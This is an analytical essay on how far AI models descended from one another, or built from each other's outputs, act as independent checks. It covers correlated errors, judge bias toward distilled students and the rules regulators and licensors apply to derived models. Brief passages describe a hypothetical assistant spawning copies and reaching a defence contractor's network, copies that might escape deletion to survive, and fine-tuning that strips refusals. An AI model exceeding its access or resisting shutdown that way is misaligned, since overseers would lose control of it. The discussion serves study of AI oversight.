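On Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much for shared errors as having the same developer. This fits the hypothesis that capable models converge, but some of the effect may come from the questions. Strong models miss mainly the hard questions, including those with a tempting wrong option. And when the answer key is wrong, two strong models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to right than others.

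Models can share an architecture, or design, without sharing an ancestor. The one informative pair on Helm for copied weights is a Llama 3.2 model that handles images and the related Llama 3.1 language model. They gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of such questions, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking them. Such close agreement is hard to explain without some hidden connection.

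Shared errors can have large effects. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got no interview, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

### Relatives compared with strangers

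Studies from 2026 compare relatives with strangers more directly, by correlating their errors. The correlation is 1 if two models always err together and 0 if one model's errors are no help in predicting the other's. They cover quite different tasks:

- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct.
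- *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used reasoning problems.
- Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities.

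| Study | Same model, asked again | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* | – | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Kohli | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Li and Hai | 0.84 | no clear difference | about 0.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 | no clear difference | 0.59 (any two models) |

The studies measure correlation in different ways, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Asking the same model again gives nearly the same errors, but the difference in correlation between related and unrelated models is small or undetectable. Even the small differences are unreliable. In *LLMs as a Jury*, models from different families were more correlated than models from the same family in three of five tests. Kohli's three most correlated pairs were all of models from different families, and the highest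 correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen had more similar errors than two Qwens of different sizes.

These studies are imperfect tests of lineage because "family" mostly means a brand. Two sizes of Qwen share a training recipe but may well have started from separate random weights, which would make them different lineages by descent. There is less evidence on models with copied weights. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) examined the attention heads (small components that weigh earlier text) that track whether an answer fits the supplied text. Fine-tuned models largely kept their base model's pattern of heads. The correlation between Vicuna, which descends from Llama, and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.10, rising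 to 0.31 after the researchers rotated one model's internal coordinates to match the other's. Unrelated models may therefore make the same mistakes through rather different internal mechanisms.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

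Unrelated models may share errors because of similar training data, widespread misconceptions or faulty questions, according to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which found confident errors common to an OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude. Faulty questions don't seem to be the main cause. An audit of the estimation questions flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error by only 5.3%. Difficulty doesn't explain much either. Kohli compared the panel's accuracy with what independent judges would have achieved, and at most 13.5% of the shortfall on the main dataset came from questions that people also found hard. Similar training data is the most likely of the three causes, because developers share many web pages and teacher models, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

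*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is inevitable because unexpected events cause errors in everyone's forecasts, but the correlation among human forecasters is usually only 0.1–0.3.

### Judges that favour their own students

Exam questions have right answers. Developers also use models to judge other models' writing, where taste matters, and here some kinds of relatedness have a large effect. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own text:

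1. They gave 30,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and collected the answers.
2. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's.
3. The two students answered new questions. Each teacher then compared the students' answers and picked the better one.

Suppose a student wins a share $W_{\text{own}}$ of the comparisons when its own teacher judges and $W_{\text{other}}$ when the other teacher does. Its leakage score is

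$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar W}{\bar W}, \qquad \bar W = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2},$$

and the researchers averaged the scores of the two students. A student that wins 60% before its own teacher and 40% before the other has a score of 20%. They then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text.

| Who wrote the student's training text | Average score |
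|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative from the same developer | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative from the same developer | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's text reached the student through an intermediate Mistral, and the bias hardly weakened. Style is easy to pass on because every training example shows it. However, the student was also a Mistral, which may have helped preserve the bias.

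A link through training text thus produced more bias than a shared brand did. Tracing lineage only through weights would miss that link. But the effect isn't universal. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead of Gemini, the score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students, perhaps because those two teachers produce similar text.

The judges favored their own students' answers even though they could identify those students only about as well as by guessing. A small classifier, however, could tell three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was weakest on mathematics and stronger on subjective tasks such as writing.

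Shared errors also distort judging on questions that have a right answer. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or with the same architecture.

### Similar answers across developers

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no right or wrong answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or describing a phone case, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The average similarity in meaning between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so its answers were almost as similar to an American model's as to another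 Chinese model's.

The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the similarity scores need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests, which score close to zero. But two answers to the same request resemble each other anyway, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold that the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, but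 nobody collected human answers to the same requests for comparison.

The critics also do not dispute that the models favour the same ideas. They asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

Studies of values report even more agreement. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) put 3,000 everyday dilemmas to ten leading models, and the correlation between their decisions was 0.99–1.00 for every pair, while people varied widely. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted human values into typical profiles and found that most leading models were closest to the same one. If unrelated models agree this closely, related models can't agree much more, and lineage would hardly affect a count based on such questions.

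### Turning similarity into a number

Ecologists have a formula for how many fully distinct species would give the same diversity as a set of partly similar ones. They call the result an effective number. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed this version in 2012. Let $p_i$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, and $z_{ij}$ the similarity of types $i$ and $j$, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) gives the measure as

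$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i \Big(\sum_j z_{ij}\,p_j\Big)^{q-1}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-q}},$$

where a higher order $q$ gives less weight to rare types. At $q = 2$ it becomes

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, z_{ij}}.$$

The double sum is the average similarity of two models drawn at random, where the same model may come up twice. With $n$ equally common models there are $n^2$ possible draws. In $n$ of them a model meets itself, with similarity 1, and in the other $n(n-1)$ it meets a different model, with average similarity $s$. The average over all draws is therefore

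$$\frac{n + n(n-1)s}{n^2} = \frac{1+(n-1)s}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_2 = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)s}.$$

Ten models with an average similarity of $s = 0.6$ count as $10/6.4$, or about 1.6, independent models. At a similarity of 0.2, they count as $10/2.8$, or about 3.6. Each additional model adds less, because the total can never exceed $1/s$, which is about 1.7 in the first case and 5 in the second. Going from ten models to a hundred at a similarity of 0.6 adds less than 0.1.

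One advantage of the measure is that it doesn't require deciding first where a lineage ends. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that merging two identical species leaves the result unchanged, and shows that splitting one species into two very similar ones barely changes it. A thousand exact copies of one model would therefore add no diversity.

One still has to choose a criterion, however, when defining similarity. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) measures similarity, in one example, by the share of evolutionary time that two species spent as one, and *How to partition diversity* (2014) calls the result for ancestry-based similarity the "effective number of distinct lineages". For AI models, one could use the share of training that two models had in common before they separated. Two fine-tunes with 95% in common would then count as $2/1.95$, or 1.03, lineages. Ten base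 models with separate initializations would count as ten, even if they made very similar mistakes.

For mistakes, statisticians reach the same formula by another route. Suppose that each of $n$ voters has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and that every two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is $\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. An average of $m$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$, and setting the two equal gives

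$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, adding similar judges could never raise this above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for any panel whose errors are equally and positively correlated. In the study of estimates, 30 answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. Panels of ten human annotators on Kohli's datasets were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong.

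The formula needs a similarity scale on which zero means unrelated. On the scale used in *Artificial Hivemind*, two answers with different ideas typically score 0.7, so any number of models would count as at most about 1.4 models, even if no two ever had the same idea.

### When families differ

An average hides whether the similarity is concentrated within families. Let $n$ models fall into families of $m$ each, with similarity $a$ inside a family and $b$ between families. Each model then has $m-1$ relatives and $n-m$ strangers, and the effective number is

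$$D_2 = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,a+(n-m)\,b}.$$

The table applies this to ten models. The first results column assumes sharply separated families, and the other two use correlations from the 2026 studies.

| Ten models arranged as | $a=0.9$, $b=0.2$ | *Hidden Clones* (0.67, 0.53) | Kohli (0.44, 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family of ten | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Two families of five | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Five families of two | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
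| Ten families of one | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

With the measured correlations, choosing ten models from ten families instead of from a single family raises the effective number of models by only 0.2 or 0.3, whereas it would more than triple that number if the families were sharply separated. An organisation that wants independent checks would therefore gain little by buying from more developers. It would do better to measure which models make different mistakes and pick those, whatever their origin.

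Assuming equal shares can also overstate the effective number of models. If one of the ten models handles 91% of the work and the others handle 1% each, the effective number drops from 3.6 to 1.2, even at a similarity of 0.2.

### From test questions to choices

The argument that many AI systems would keep each other in check depends on what they do when their aims or instructions conflict, and exam errors are a poor proxy for that. Games with incentives are a slightly better one. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name any city, colour, flower and so on. Some only had to answer, while others would earn a reward for matching a partner's answer or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

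| | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Pairs of models that agreed more without any incentive also tended to agree more in both games, so similarity on neutral questions partly predicts similarity in strategic choices. But the prediction can fail badly for individual models. On neutral questions, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 seemed similarly uniform, matching their own copies 92% and 89% of the time. When models were rewarded for differing, Gemma still matched its copies 93% of the time, while Claude matched its copies only 26% of the time.

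Models' self-reports are a poor guide too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, models' questionnaire answers about their values had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the values behind their decisions. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context shifts its preferences far more than rewording the question does. Two copies of one model could therefore act less alike in different jobs than the tests suggest, and two unrelated models could act more alike in the same job.

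An effective number is therefore specific to the task on which it was measured. Kohli's 2.18 applies to nine models classifying pairs of sentences. Learning how many of the nine would resist an instruction to conceal a fault would require giving all nine that instruction and comparing what they do, which none of these studies has done.

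## Where laws, licences and public programmes draw the line

Regulators, licensors and funding agencies have to decide whether a derived model is new, because that determines who must comply with the rules, who must give credit and who receives the money. The European Union and two American states measure the computing power used to make a model. The South Korean government looks mainly for copied weights, and some of Meta's licences also cover text that its models generated.

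### A third of the original compute

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act doesn't specify when a company that alters someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the usual test is whether the change uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

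DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model can serve as an example. For some large language models that are dense, meaning that they use all their weights for every token, the Commission accepts the estimate

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Qwen2.5-32B is a dense model with about 32.5 billion weights, and Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then trained it on R1's examples, which come to 8 billion tokens at a generous estimate.

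| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's original training | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| One third of that | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| One pass through DeepSeek's examples | $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ |

DeepSeek used about 0.04% of the original compute per pass, so under this test it would not be the provider of the model it publishes under its own name. To qualify, it would have needed about 750 times as much training. Both compute estimates use the same number of weights, so the test amounts to comparing token counts, and the threshold is 6 trillion tokens.

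If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the fraction. The Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations, and the fixed threshold is a third of that, about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$.

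The fallback is usually much stricter than the main test, so a company that builds on a model can take on a provider's duties because the original developer disclosed too little. Suppose a company used $10^{23}$ operations to modify Qwen2.5-32B. That is under 3% of the original compute, so the company would not become the provider. If Alibaba had published nothing from which to estimate the original compute, the same work would make the company a provider.

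The answer also depends on who does the training. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run begins as part of the same model, however much compute it takes. If Alibaba doubled the training of Qwen2.5-32B, there would still be one model, but if DeepSeek did the same work, it would become the provider of a modified one. The Commission says it defines a model this broadly because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends.

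### What compute leaves out

Compute is a weak guide to how much a model has changed. DeepSeek made an ordinary base model good at competition mathematics with a small amount of extra training. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring changes in behaviour instead. Regulators could compare the abilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to individual questions. When that costs too much, they could predict the change from the fine-tuning method and the amount of data and compute. The researchers concede that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one, and leave the cut-off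 to policymakers. Their proposal applies the similarity view of lineage to regulation, and has the same difficulty with thresholds.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold but adding a check for whether the change creates or increases a risk. That seems the better fix for a safety law, since a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals. But it would also make it harder for a company to predict whether it will become a provider.

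Distillation gets lenient treatment when the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that it does above $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission's rules for reaching that total follow the weights:

- A developer who merges models, or starts from existing weights, must include the compute that produced those weights. Averaging two independent models that took $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations each would give a total of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, above the line, although the averaging itself costs almost nothing.
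- A developer who distils a model must include the compute for generating the training text, even text that it later discards, unless the text is publicly available. It need not include the compute that went into training the teacher.

The omission is large. R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so generating 8 billion tokens takes roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Training its base model took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, over 5,000 times as much. A developer could therefore distil a very advanced model into a new one and stay far below the threshold. If the Commission became aware of the new model's abilities, it could still designate the model as a systemic risk because of them.

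The one-third test seems not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of that July's amendments to the Act, lists none that affects it. The test is not binding law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. On 24 August, its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

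Most companies that become providers by modifying a model only have to document their own changes and training data. If the model they modified has systemic risk, they take on the heavier duties of assessing and reducing that risk.

### California and New York

California's advanced AI law, SB 53, covers "frontier models", general models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A model can therefore become a frontier model after its main training has ended.

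Suppose a base model took $9.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and further training takes another $5 \times 10^{24}$. The total is $1.01 \times 10^{26}$, so the result counts as a frontier model under California law. The further training is about 5% of the original compute, so in the EU it would create no new provider.

The law is less clear about who is responsible when one company trains the base model and another fine-tunes it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the law as applying to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. Read literally, this might include anyone who fine-tunes, even slightly, a base model that is already above the threshold. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, so most fine-tuners are exempt from them.

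An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That is 30% of the $10^{26}$ operations that the bill required of an original model, close to the fraction that the EU later chose. But the bill's threshold for fine-tuning was fixed, so it would not have risen for larger models.

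New York's RAISE Act briefly treated distillation as a form of descent. When the governor signed it in December 2025, the act covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as any model made by distilling one of them. A&O Shearman, a law firm, describes distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A small model could therefore have counted as a frontier model because it was distilled from one.

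The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that removed the cost threshold and the clause on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training uses more than $10^{26}$ operations.

The deleted clause would not have covered DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, because R1's base model was trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power needed to meet the threshold. It might have covered a Chinese model trained on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, if Astra was above the threshold and the student was smaller and similarly capable. New York would then have had to prove where the student's training text came from, which the American government has so far failed to do in public. The amended law is easier to apply, but it does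 not cover distillation, the cheapest way to reproduce an advanced model's abilities.

### A licence that follows the text

Licences can base descent on training text as well as weights. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, which Meta wrote for its published Llama models, anyone who uses the model "or any outputs or results" to train or improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same clause. A distributed model that was trained from random weights on Llama's answers would therefore need "Llama" in its name, although a test of its weights would show no relation to Llama.

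Meta's earlier terms were stricter. The *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) forbade using the model or its output to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Permission therefore depended on whether the model being improved belonged to the Llama 2 family. Meta relaxed this with Llama 3.1, and its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that developers may now train other models on the output if they give the required credit.

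Permissive licences require far less. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who passes on the weights to keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. It has no rule about names and doesn't cover text that the model generates. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allows developers to distil it. DeepSeek could therefore choose any name for the Qwen model it trained by distillation, and anyone who trains another model on that model's answers doesn't have to mention Alibaba.

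The naming requirement is easy to breach. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into Llama 3.1-8B, whose licence has the same clause, but published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which doesn't begin with "Llama".

The naming duty would also become unworkable if other companies copied it, because a developer who trained one model on text from two such families would have to put each family's name first. It is also unclear how far the duty extends along the indirect chains that ModSleuth uncovered. In one of them, Llama's output consisted of ratings that helped to select web pages for another company's model, rather than the pages themselves.

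A licensor's terms can also affect how the EU treats a model. The Commission exempts providers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the licence requires companies with many users to get separate permission, as Llama's licences do. So two fine-tunes with equal compute and similar abilities may face different rules because one started from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model.

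### "From scratch" in South Korea

In 2025 the South Korean government started a contest to produce a national base model that would not depend on foreign companies. Five consortia entered. The government planned to eliminate one about every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Benchmarks made up 40% of the score in the opening round, expert review 35% and user testing 25%.

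The Ministry of Science and ICT also required developers to do everything themselves, from the design to the main training run, and it excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models however well they performed, Digital Today reports. Koreans used the English phrase "from scratch" when discussing this requirement. After the five teams presented their models in December 2025, critics accused two of the teams of using Chinese weights.

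Critics pointed to a resemblance between Solar Open 100B, a model from the start-up Upstage, and GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They compared the models' normalization weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer, and found very high cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Upstage denied copying and presented its training records in public.

High values are normal for weights of this kind, even in unrelated models. Normalization weights are mostly positive and tend to cluster around a common value. Take two unrelated lists whose entries both have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their cosine similarity is about

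$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma/\mu)^2}.$$

If the entries typically vary by 20% around their mean, the cosine similarity is 0.96 even without copying. Subtracting the mean from each list first would bring the figure close to zero for unrelated models, and only the remaining similarity would be evidence of copying. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the weights, which differed. In the later layers, the lists had vector lengths of up to about 70 in Solar and 100 to 140 in GLM models. The comparison gave no good reason to believe Upstage had copied Zhipu's weights, and the ministry let Upstage advance.

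Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, was correctly accused of using Alibaba's vision encoder in its model HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think. A vision encoder is a separate network that turns images into numbers for the language model. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% between Naver's encoder and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Such a high similarity is much stronger evidence of copying for ordinary weights, which average close to zero, than for normalization weights. The accusation does not depend on this figure, because Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder.

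On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver, although it had passed the benchmark test, as Digital Today notes. The ministry judged independence in three respects, which The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) sets out:

- *Technical:* the team must train the whole model from scratch with its own design, data and methods, though it may use open-source tools.
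- *Policy:* the country must keep control of the model, free of restrictions in foreign licences.
- *Ethical:* the team must be open about what it borrowed and comply with open-source licences.

*LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (Inven Global, 2026) reports that officials gave the encoder's weights as the reason for the decision. In Naver's defence, SemiAnalysis points out that the encoders are separate networks. They are also usually much smaller than the language models they are attached to. If a model belonged to whoever supplied most of its weights, this one would almost certainly be Naver's, but the ministry based its decision on one borrowed component.

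That strictness is hard to justify on grounds of control alone, since Naver could keep running its copy of an openly licensed encoder whatever Alibaba did later. It makes more sense if the aim was to prove that Korean companies can build every part themselves, because a model with foreign weights could score well on benchmarks without proving this.

The ministry seems to have had some doubts about an all-or-nothing rule. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ministry was considering graded standards for "from scratch" in the next round, with points for each. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply. In June, Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) presented the company's own vision encoder. In September, a consortium led by Naver's cloud division won a separate government contract to build a Korean cybersecurity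 model (The Korea Times, 2026).

### Whose model is it?

Whether Naver's model counts as independent depends on the criterion. Naver presumably spent far more compute on the language model than Alibaba had spent on the encoder, so the model would count as Naver's own work under a compute-based test like the EU's. The Korean ministry looked at the weights and found the model insufficiently independent. If the encoder had come from Llama 3.2, Meta's licence would have required the model's name to begin with "Llama".

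The table applies each criterion to this model, to DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, and to a hypothetical student model trained from random weights on Llama 3.2's answers. Each entry gives the company to which that criterion would assign the model.

| Model | Compute spent | Weights copied | Outputs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think | Naver | Partly Alibaba | Naver, as far as is known |
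| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Alibaba | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
| Student of Llama 3.2 from random weights | Its developer | Its developer | Meta |

The criteria also differ in who can check them. Regulators mostly depend on the developer for compute figures, and the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. A company that estimates its modification used 28% of the original model's compute could therefore have used more than a third. Outsiders can test for copied weights if both models are public, though the Solar case shows that a badly chosen measure can lead them to suspect the wrong company. Training on another model's output leaves no reliable trace in the weights, so a licensor who suspects it needs the developer's records or an admission.

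## How many independent actors a set of models contains

Knowing whose model is running doesn't settle how many parties can act on their own. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who asks a Claude assistant to fix a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on an OpenAI model, and sends out a group of small, cheap Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house, because something in this collection of AIs connected it to a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains.

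The number depends on what we count. The story contains at least three *lineages* if Claude, the OpenAI model and Qwen each began from separate random weights. It contains eighteen *running copies* of Claude alone. A *centre of decision* is a person, company or AI system that decides what it does without another party deciding it first, and the story could contain one (the owner, who tapped "Yes") or a dozen. A centre of decision is an independent actor only if its choices don't follow from a cause it shares with the others.

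Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways to identify decision-makers. "Thin" identification links each action of an AI to a human or company responsible for it. "Thick" identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that neither a model nor a running copy reliably corresponds to one such unit, because a cluster of copies may share one goal or have several that conflict.

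### Rival products on one base

Harvey, a legal software company, introduced its first model, Tenet, in August 2026. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes it as a version of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, that Harvey and Fireworks AI trained further for long legal tasks. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had done something similar in March with Composer 2. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that the model was built on Moonshot's older Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor then built Composer 2.5 from the same saved K2.5 weights.

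| Model | Starting weights | Company that trains and sells it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot's own | Moonshot |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Moonshot |
| Tenet | Kimi K3 | Harvey |

These five models belong to three companies. They form two lineages by descent of weights, or one if Moonshot built K3 from the weights of K2.5.

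The companies' interests partly conflict. Moonshot promotes K3 for legal work and reports on its Kimi website that K3 met every criterion on 26.7% of the tasks in one run of Harvey's legal benchmark, compared with 14.2% for Claude Fable 5. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many of the benchmark's held-out tasks as K3 did. A law firm could choose either model, so K3 competes with its descendant Tenet, although Moonshot also presents Tenet as an example of what K3 can do.

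Cursor put much more of its own work into Composer 2. One of its vice-presidents said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor added three times the base model's original compute, which is nine times what the EU's one-third test requires. The total is uncertain because The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the quarter as a share of pretraining only. A count by base model would still list Composer 2 as another Kimi model.

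Moonshot has limited control over what others do with K3. It can't recall or alter weights that others have downloaded, but it sets the licence and decides whether to publish its next model. Any flaw in K3 that Harvey's training didn't remove is also in Tenet. Moonshot influences Tenet in this way, but the flaw gives it control only if it knows about the flaw and can exploit it.

Companies between the model makers and the businesses that use their models also have some control. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks' platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks also helped to train Tenet. If Fireworks stopped serving both customers, two non-competing businesses on different base models could have trouble in the same week, and nobody could predict this from a list of lineages or model makers.

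### One company, several lineages

Before launching Tenet, Harvey spent years sending customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Those are presumably three lineages, but Harvey decided which model got each job and with what instructions, so the models couldn't act as three separate checks on Harvey.

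The suppliers also had some power, since each could raise its prices or withdraw a model. The Decoder notes that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which limits how freely it can set its own prices. Control over a single product can therefore be split between a company that decides what the model is asked to do and another that decides whether it runs.

Shareholdings also complicate the count. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, yet Harvey designed Tenet to replace OpenAI's models in its product. The investment evidently doesn't determine which models Harvey uses, but it might still matter in a dispute where OpenAI had more at stake.

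### Why copies might act as one

Companies at least have owners and addresses. It is harder to say how many actors there are when one company runs thousands of copies of one model. The classic argument for counting such copies as a single actor comes from Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. It concerns brain emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic a particular person's brain well enough to do that person's work:

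1. Someone saves an emulation at its most alert, makes a fresh copy for every short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold.
2. The method requires copies that accept deletion. A copy that cares mainly about its own survival would try to escape. One that cares about a goal it shares with the other copies would not, because they will carry on.
3. Experience might change a copy's values. The group prevents this by replacing each copy with a fresh one from the saved original before it drifts.
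4. In an unregulated market, copying continues until wages barely cover the cost of computing. Even a modest advantage then lets the self-sacrificing groups outbid everyone else for computers.

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The argument therefore depends on those aims being both shared and stable. Identical weights don't guarantee this in language models, because their aims depend partly on their instructions. For example, two copies of Claude with the same weights can negotiate for opposite sides of a sale.

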